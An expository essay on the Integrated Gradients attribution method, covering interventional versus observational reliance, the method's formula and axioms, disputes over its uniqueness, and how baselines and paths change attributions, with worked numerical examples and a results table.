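# Integrated Gradients and the causal neighbourhood of an input

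## What it means for a network to rely on part of its input

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a particular input by giving each part of that input a number, meant as that part's share of the output. The parts, or features, are usually pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or entries such as age and income in a loan application. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published one of the standard methods, Integrated Gradients, in 2017. Engineers can use it to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use it to see which pixels of an X-ray led to a diagnosis. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) used it to detect images that somebody had altered to make a network misclassify them, in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*.

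All of these uses assume that a network relies on the features with high attributions. But "relies on" has several meanings, and a network can rely on a feature in one sense and not in another.

### Labels, scores and slopes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of Integrated Gradients on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, uses a 22-layer Inception network. The network takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel in an image and returns scores for 1,000 labels. For a photograph of a fireboat, a vessel that fights fires on ships and shorelines, the score for "fireboat" is 0.999961.

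That score is a probability. The network first computes a raw score for each label, called the logit, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, instead takes the logit of one label as the quantity to explain. The choice matters because a feature that only raises a rival label's logit lowers the probability of "fireboat" but does not change the fireboat logit.

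A score can also change without changing the label. Suppose the two highest logits for an image are 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". A change to the image that lowers only the "dog" logit, by 1.5, leaves the label as "dog". If the "cat" logit had been 4, the same change would have made the label "cat". Attributions divide up a score, while the 2019 detection method uses the label, so a feature can have a large attribution without affecting the label.

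The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient and is the same everywhere. In a deep network, it varies from one input to the next and can be badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who invented Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(x, 5), the smaller of x and 5. At x = 8 the output is 5, and changing x to 7.9 or 8.1 leaves it at 5, so the slope is zero. Yet lowering x to 0 reduces the output to 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by summing slopes over a series of inputs that leads from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

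*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) concludes that gradients describe small perturbations and do not capture the causal influence of an input on an output. This seems right in general. The problem comes from the function's curvature, since for a linear model the slope multiplied by the size of the change gives the exact effect.

### Taking a feature out and putting it in

The direct way to learn what a feature does is to set it to a chosen value, hold the other features fixed, and run the model again to see how the output changes. This is called an intervention, and anyone who can run a classifier can use it to compare the two outcomes on the same input. Medicine has no exact equivalent, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it.

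Observing a model and intervening on its inputs can lead to different conclusions about what it relies on. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value of the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. Observed values of x₂ therefore predict the output perfectly, since the average output is 1 among cases with x₂ = 1 and 0 among cases with x₂ = 0. But if we set x₂ by hand and let x₁ vary as it usually does, the average output is 1/2 whichever value we give x₂. The intervention shows that the model ignores x₂, which the observed data alone could not show.

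*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) sets out two natural ways to intervene, as tests of necessity and sufficiency. A feature is necessary if removing it changes the model's decision. It is sufficient if adding it to an input that had a different label produces that decision.

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" whenever a picture contains a dog's head or a dog's tail. In a photograph with both, covering just one of them doesn't change the label, so neither is necessary. Each is sufficient, because pasting either one into a picture of an empty lawn produces "dog". If the classifier instead required both, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient alone. It would be odd to conclude that the first classifier does not rely on heads and tails. Such redundancy is probably common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information,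 and it is a good reason to remove features in groups.

"Removing" also needs a definition, since a pixel always has some value. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) gives a strict one for a single feature. Write M(e) for the model's output on an input e. The feature x is necessary for that output if and only if some other value b exists for which

M(e with x set to b) ≠ M(e).

Checking this takes one run of the model for each possible value. That is feasible for a grey pixel with 256 levels but impossible for a continuous measurement. In practice, experimenters try one replacement value, often black, so they can miss a feature that would change the label if it were set to white.

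*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) applies the tests to sets of features and averages over many replacements drawn from a reference distribution, instead of using a single one. A set is necessary, to within a tolerance ε, if averaging it out brings the model's output within ε of its average output when no features are known. A set is sufficient if holding it fixed and averaging over everything else keeps the output within ε of the original. Pasting a tail onto a lawn is a different test of sufficiency, because it checks only one new picture. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a definition similar to the averaged one, in which a feature value is fully sufficient when no change to the other features can alter the output. That is far more demanding than success in one new picture, so a claim of sufficiency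 is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) applies the same tests to the label an input ought to have, which is a fact about the world. In one of its example texts, the word "Titanic" is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, because adding or deleting the word would not change the label, though a trained model might still depend on it.

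DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different sources, as several published systems had done. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps frequently highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that tell left from right, which differed in style between the sources. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive images and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

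So the marker was a cause of the network's output, though not of anybody's illness. The maps alone would have left room for doubt about its effect on the output, but the swap, an intervention on the image, removed that doubt.

The choice between the two questions depends on what one wants to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of an attribution method based on Shapley values, a game-theory rule that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features, as setting x₂ by hand did above. The observational version keeps them, so a feature can receive credit through its correlation with another. In a model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, the observational version gave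 some credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

This would be useless to a rejected loan applicant. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them in turn to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further under the interventional ranking. The test measured only predicted risk, not whether the applicants would have repaid. In their second case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse model, which keeps few features. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and not always the right one, so spreading credit over the group helps a biologist decide what to test next.

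There is some disagreement about how causal an attribution can be. Sarpong and Commey list, among the misreadings they found in applied papers, the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They argue that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data. This requirement is surely correct for claims about drugs or diseases, but it is too strict for claims about the model. Janzing and colleagues separate the features of a real object from the numbers that go into the program. Once that is done, computing the effect of an intervention on those numbers requires only one piece of causal knowledge, that the inputs cause the output. It is still uncertain whether a given attribution method gets those effects right.

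### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it this way and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Heat maps carry the same risk, because a map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks right to a person whether or not the network used the dog.

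Nobody can observe a "true reasoning process" directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through substitutes, which rest on different assumptions and do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still described this as an open validation problem. It is easier to work with a narrower definition, under which attributions are faithful to the degree that they match the effects of stated interventions on the model. "Stated" means that the experimenter specifies which features change, what replaces them, and whether to measure the effect on the score or the label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that any such check should be one that the explanation could fail.

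### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to an image could do this, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different images. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the pictures. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after invisible noise is added.

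Such images are useful for studying reliance because part of the answer is known in advance. Restoring the original pixel values restores the original label, so the alteration as a whole is necessary for the wrong label. Which of the altered pixels cause the wrong label depends on the kind of alteration. Five kinds come up repeatedly. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) describes FGSM and PGD, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) also covers DeepFool.

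- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, shifts the pixels up or down by one small, equal amount in a single step.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, makes a change in several steps, with a cap on how far any one pixel may move.
- DeepFool makes a change close to the smallest that will carry the image into another label.
- Carlini-Wagner attacks also make a minimal change, by a chosen measure of size such as the number of pixels altered.
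- Printed patches leave most of the picture alone and cover one region with a conspicuous pattern, which can be a physical sticker.

An adversarial patch is easy to see, but it still counts as an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an adversarial example is defined by the intention to cause a mistake and need not be invisible.

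### Two collections of images, and a proposal

Much of the evidence on attributions and masking comes from two datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 features, and one of ten labels.

ImageNet is much larger and messier. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report that the full collection has 14,197,122 images. Researchers mostly use the subset from an annual competition. ImageNet's download page lists 1,000 labels for this subset, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked them. When Russakovsky and colleagues went through 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

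Two features of ImageNet affect what a change of label means. The labels include 120 breeds of dog, so a small loss of detail could turn one breed into another. And every photograph has exactly one official label, even if it shows several things. The inventors of Integrated Gradients found an image that ImageNet had labelled "cabbage butterfly" and the network had labelled "strainer", and the picture did contain a strainer. If masking some pixels changes the network's label from one object in the picture to another, neither label is necessarily a mistake.

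Jha and colleagues used both datasets to test the hypothesis that an adversarial image gets its wrong label from a relatively small number of features with high attributions. They computed Integrated Gradients for an image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with those of a reference image, such as an all-black one, and ran the network again to see whether the label changed. When a small share of pixels was replaced, most ordinary images kept their labels but most adversarial images did not, so they proposed treating a label change after few replacements as a sign of tampering. Their causal reading of this result depends on whether high attributions identify the features that the decision depends on.

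## How Integrated Gradients computes an attribution

Neural networks can level off just as min(x, 5) does above 5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input and one ReLU, a standard building block that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

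The output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a method that uses only this gradient assigns x an attribution of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

The scores of large networks flatten out in the same way. In the fireboat example on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, the score is almost 1, but multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and adding up the results gives 0.000046. The bloggers dimmed the photograph in stages down to black and found that the score rose with brightness only up to about 20% of full brightness. The gradients highlighted the boat and its spout of water at low brightness, where the score was still rising, but highlighted irrelevant pixels below a bridge at full brightness. So it makes sense to collect gradients from black to the original photograph.

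### The formula

Let F be the score for one label, x the input and x′ the baseline. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the point at α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% brightness. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to feature i at that point, and the integral averages this slope over the whole line. The attribution is this average slope multiplied by the factor in front, which is the feature's change from baseline to input. A feature whose value equals its baseline value therefore always gets zero, so a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution even if the score depends on them.

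For the small network above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

With two features, Integrated Gradients divides the change in output between them. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 again. The two attributions add up to 6, the output at (2, 3). Multiplying the gradient at the input by the same distances would have given 6 to each feature, for a total of 12.

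That the attributions add up to the change in the output is no accident. This property is completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. Write h(α) for the score at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Then

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This is the gradient theorem, which also holds for curved paths. If the baseline scores close to zero, as a black image usually does, the attributions add up to roughly the input's score, F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when people use the score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium.

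The completeness proof has to handle the kinks that ReLUs put in the score. The 2017 paper assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that have a gradient at almost every point of the path.

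Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever its inputs are equal, so there are no slopes to average on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An exact tie is probably rare in practice, but near a tie, a small change in the input can shift all the attribution from one feature to the other. At the input (1, 0.99), x₁ is larger at every point on the line after (0, 0) and gets all the attribution, while at (0.99, 1), x₂ gets all of it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proved that attributions can be this sensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max functions. It also showed that the sensitivity is bounded when the gradient varies smoothly enough.

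### Approximating the integral

For most networks nobody can solve the integral exactly, so a program evaluates the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1, …, m

This is a right-hand sum, because it takes the slope at the end of each step. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with four steps, the slopes for x₁ are 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Their average is 1.875, and multiplying it by x₁ = 2 gives 3.75 instead of the exact value, 3. The attribution of x₂ is also 3.75. With 50 steps, both fall to 3.06.

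Completeness provides a check on the approximation error. Running the model on the input and on the baseline, then subtracting the outputs, gives the correct total of 6. Four steps give a total of 7.5, and 50 steps give 6.12. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise developers to compare the totals and add steps if they disagree. Their translation network was so nonlinear that it needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

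The check can miss errors because the gap measures their sum, and errors of opposite sign cancel. Take F = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. Four steps give 1.25 and −1.25, which add up to the correct total of 0 although both are off by 0.25.

It is safer to watch the individual attributions as the number of steps grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for a related method that attributes the output to pathways through a network, using 1,012 images of the digit 3 and between 8 and 512 steps. With 8 steps, the completeness gap was already below 1% of the change in output. By 64 steps, the lists of top-ranked pathways overlapped by more than 0.9 with the reference lists on the vast majority of images. So 64 steps may be enough for someone who only needs the ranking, at least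 on images this simple. Language models can need far more steps. *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

Better placement of the points can reduce the cost. Write s(α) for the slope of the score with respect to one feature along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper bound on the error of a sum that takes the slope at the start of each step:

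½ × Σₖ |s′(αₖ)| × (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²

The error comes mainly from where the slope changes quickly, so the paper's algorithm chooses sample points to minimize the bound on this error. With even spacing, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. In the x₁x₂ example, the error in each attribution is exactly 3/m.

For some functions, a few points remove the error entirely. For x₁x₂, a single gradient at the midpoint (1, 1.5) gives the exact attributions, 3 and 3, because the slopes grow linearly along the path. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, extended this idea to graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules. They built the network only from operations that keep the score a polynomial in the inputs, which rules out ReLUs and the usual normalisation layers. With L blocks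 that each square their inputs, 2ᴸ⁻¹ well-chosen points give the exact integral, so three blocks need four points. The result is exact for the logit but not for the probability that softmax computes from it.

### Axioms from cost sharing

A small numerical error only shows that the program computed the formula correctly. Whether the formula divides credit well is a separate matter, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would settle it. If altering the top-ranked pixels lowers the score, the ranking may be good, or the network may simply never have seen such a strange image. So they began with axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have. Besides completeness, they list four:

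- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. If the score does not depend on a feature at all, the feature must get zero.
- Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their designers built them.
- Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
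- Symmetry applies to two features that one can swap without ever changing the score. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

Plain gradients fail the first part of sensitivity, as the saturating network shows. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because of completeness. When only one feature differs from the baseline, the others don't change along the path and get zero attribution, so the whole change in the output is attributed to the feature that differs.

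Some rival methods fail implementation invariance. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation both pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, so the layout of the layers affects the result. The 2017 paper gives two small networks that compute the same function in different ways:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while each of the rival methods gives the two networks different attributions.

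These requirements come from economics. Suppose several towns build a waterworks together, and F(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x. An attribution is a town's share of the cost, and completeness means that the shares add up to the total. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such problems in 1974, and Integrated Gradients is the same rule with a network's score in place of the cost.

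Shapley-Shubik, another rule from the cost-sharing literature, is the method behind Shapley values. It switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), it gives 1/2 to each feature. Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection, that Shapley-Shubik takes too much computation, is stronger. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the number of orders is the factorial of 10,000, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

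### The dispute over uniqueness

The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is essentially the only method with the right properties, but both steps of the argument were wrong as stated. First, the paper cited a cost-sharing theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 to claim that only path methods, which sum gradients along any path from baseline to input, straight or not, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. Second, it offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

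Lerma and Lucas found that symmetry doesn't force the path to be straight. It requires two features to stay equal along the path only if they start at the same value and end at the same value. Otherwise the path can bend. One such path raises all the features at the same speed and stops each when it reaches its final value. From (0, 0) to (2, 3), it passes through (2, 2). For x₁x₂, each feature is attributed 2 on the first stretch, and x₂ is attributed 2 more on the second. The resulting attributions of 2 and 4 satisfy completeness and the other four axioms, but the straight line gives 3 and 3. Lerma and Lucas used a more contrived curve, which they called artificial, and saw no reason to abandon straight lines. That seems sensible in practice, but a uniqueness theorem has to rule out artificial paths too.

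Lundstrom and colleagues found the problem with the first step. Friedman's theorem is about costs that never fall when demand rises and bills that are never negative. A network's score can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this allows paths that double back. For the earlier function x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), one such path goes to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises by 1 on the second as x₁ changes, and falls by 1 on the third as x₂ changes, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They add up to the correct total of 0 and satisfy every axiom in the first step, yet x₂ gets a negative share even though it ends where it began. No path without backtracking, or average of such paths, could produce these attributions.

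They repaired the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the score. At least for smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. For networks with ReLUs, the result also requires that the paths do not run along the kinks. Both Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik belong to this family.

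Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then singled out the straight line. They required that attributions stay the same when we change a feature's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjust the model to match. The equal-speed path fails this test. If we measure x₂ in units one and a half times as large, the input (2, 3) becomes (2, 2), the path becomes straight, and the attributions change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3. Among methods that use a single path without backtracking, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

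The same paper also proves uniqueness in other ways. One proof starts from how a method should treat products of powers. Suppose the score is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, the baseline is zero and both features equal 2. Shapley-Shubik splits the credit evenly, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it, in proportion to the number of times x₁ appears in the product. Another proof uses the rule that if the score is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change.

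So Integrated Gradients is unique only if you accept the extra axioms. The axiom about units is persuasive for a loan application that mixes ages with incomes, but less obviously necessary for a grey image, whose pixels all share one scale. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, and expect other axioms to favour other methods in other settings.

### What the axioms leave open

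The axioms don't determine the baseline, and the basic ones don't determine the path either. But *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed smooth path, a set of axioms for dividing credit along it allows only one formula, which sums gradients along that path. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This is right about dividing credit, but what a model would do if somebody changed a feature doesn't depend on anybody's preferences.

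Little about such changes follows from the axioms. The first part of sensitivity comes closest, but it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature, and photographs differ from a black image in thousands. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not address interactions between features, and the multiplication example shows that two models can therefore have the same attributions but respond differently to the same change. At (2, 3), the product x₁x₂ and the linear model 1.5x₁ + x₂ both output 6, and with a baseline of zero both give attributions of 3 and 3. Setting x₁ to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the linear model's output to 3.

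## How the baseline and the path change the attributions

Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the total. Suppose a model responds to the darkness of a single grey pixel, with F(x) = 1 − x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its output for a black pixel is 1. With a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is 0, as it is for any black pixel. With a white baseline, the pixel changes by −1 and the slope is −1, so the attribution is 1. Both attributions satisfy completeness because each equals the difference in outputs, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the black baseline and 1 − 0 = 1 for the white one.

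*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect in a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts get no attribution from a black baseline. Any other single-colour baseline likewise gives no attribution to pixels of that colour. A baseline of zeros can give even stranger results in medical records. If a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, it will predict a high risk for a patient with a reading of 0, which would be fatal, but a zero baseline gives blood sugar no attribution for that risk. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) look for medically meaningful baselines instead in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*.

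Sometimes the question an attribution is meant to answer suggests which baseline to use. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, suggests that someone who asks why a bank rejected an application rather than accepting it should compare the rejected application with accepted ones. *FRInGe* (2026) mentions a similar case from particle physics, where averaging over baselines from background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

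Photographs rarely have such an obvious baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues tried several. Moving every pixel to whichever extreme is further away leaves no pixel unchanged, but the result still contains a lot of information about the original. With a blurred copy as the baseline, pixels that resemble their neighbours tend to receive little attribution. With random noise, any pixel that happens to match the noise receives no attribution.

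### Dividing the total along a path

Even with a fixed baseline, each feature's attribution depends on the path. Take F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight line, both partial derivatives at the point (α, α) equal α, which averages 1/2 as α goes from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 0.5. If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 while x₁ rises, because x₂ is still 0, and then rises to 1 as x₂ moves. So x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. All three pairs of attributions sum to 1 and describe the same model, in which setting either feature to 0 reduces the output to 0.

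According to Kavak and Wachinger (2026) in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, changing the path while keeping the baseline and input fixed can only move attribution from one feature to another, and only if the features interact. In a model of the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), the slope for x₁ depends only on x₁, so every path gives x₁ the same attribution, g₁(x₁) − g₁(x′₁). Image classifiers have many interactions between features, so their attributions depend on the path.

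Some of the paths below double back, and such paths can also give a nonzero attribution to a pixel that equals its baseline value. Other paths use knowledge of the features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, uses a causal graph to choose the path. The method satisfies completeness, but it needs the graph to meet certain conditions to satisfy symmetry and linearity.

### Many baselines instead of one

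Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

Each term uses a random training example x′ as the baseline and a random α between 0 and 1, so each baseline needs only one gradient. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Linearity and implementation invariance still hold, because averaging methods that satisfy them preserves both properties. Convergence is slower than with a single baseline.

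Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images by removing the top-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in the logit. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. But when they instead removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. They suggest this may be because objects usually sit near the middle of a photograph.

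Averaging over all the training data mixes baselines that the model scores very high with ones that it scores very low. Hentschel argues that the natural question is why the model gives this prediction instead of a neutral one, f₀, which carries no information about the case. In regression, f₀ is the average outcome. For a classifier, it is the set of logits that corresponds to the overall frequencies of the labels. His method, canonical Integrated Gradients, has three steps:

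1. Give each training example a weight of exp(−½(r/τ)²), where r is the gap between its prediction and f₀. The scale τ is small, for example the fifth percentile of the gaps' sizes.
2. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀.
3. Average the Integrated Gradients attributions from these examples, using the weights.

The attributions still satisfy a form of completeness, because they sum to F(x) − f₀. Hentschel illustrates the difference with the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input, (0, 0), is 1, so attributions with the average input as the baseline sum to F(x) − 1 instead of F(x) − 2. Expected gradients gives the correct total, and its average attribution over a million inputs is about 0 for both features. Canonical Integrated Gradients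 gives averages of 0.44 for x₁ and −0.44 for x₂, because inputs with nearly neutral predictions tend to have a higher x₂ than usual. The model has no interactions, so the whole difference comes from the choice of baselines.

On 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, the two methods' average attributions agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.989. For individual images, the methods shared about four of the top five pixels, but the top pixel was the same in only 55% of cases. Attributions from a black baseline shared only two or three of the top five with the canonical method. These differences matter for the 2019 detection method, which masks the top-ranked pixels of one image at a time. In a model of house prices, the canonical method was about twelve times as fast as expected gradients because it needed fewer baselines. Hentschel compared the methods' attributions, precision and speed, but did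 not test which ranking better predicts what happens when features change.

Local path integration uses baselines where the model behaves much as it does at the input. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) motivates the method with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes 2.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂ at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The paper calls this misleading because x₁ has three times the slope of x₂ at both inputs.

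The result from the zero baseline is misleading only if the question is about small changes to the input. The attributions correctly add up the slopes on the way from zero, where x₂ matters more at first. A nearby baseline doesn't guarantee a ratio of 3 to 1 either. For the input (4, 4) and the baseline (1.5, 3), the slopes are 3 and 1 along the whole line, but the distances are 2.5 and 1, so the attributions are 7.5 and 1. If the baseline is too close, saturation becomes a problem again. For min(x, 5) at x = 8, a baseline of 7 gives an attribution of 0.

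In practice, Yang and colleagues found neighbours by sorting the training images into clusters with similar logits, nine for one network and seven for another. They drew baselines from the input's own cluster. They ran two standard tests, deletion and insertion, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Deletion removes pixels in order from the highest attribution to the lowest, and a lower score means that the output falls faster. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a higher score is better.

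| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Local path integration beat expected gradients in every comparison, though only narrowly on deletion. Plain gradients had by far the best deletion score on ResNet-34, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that local path integration consistently beats all other methods.

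In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, April 2026), the baselines all lie on the line between the original baseline and the input. No sampling is necessary. The slope at α counts only for baselines that come before that point, and if they are evenly spread, their share is α. The average is therefore a single weighted integral:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

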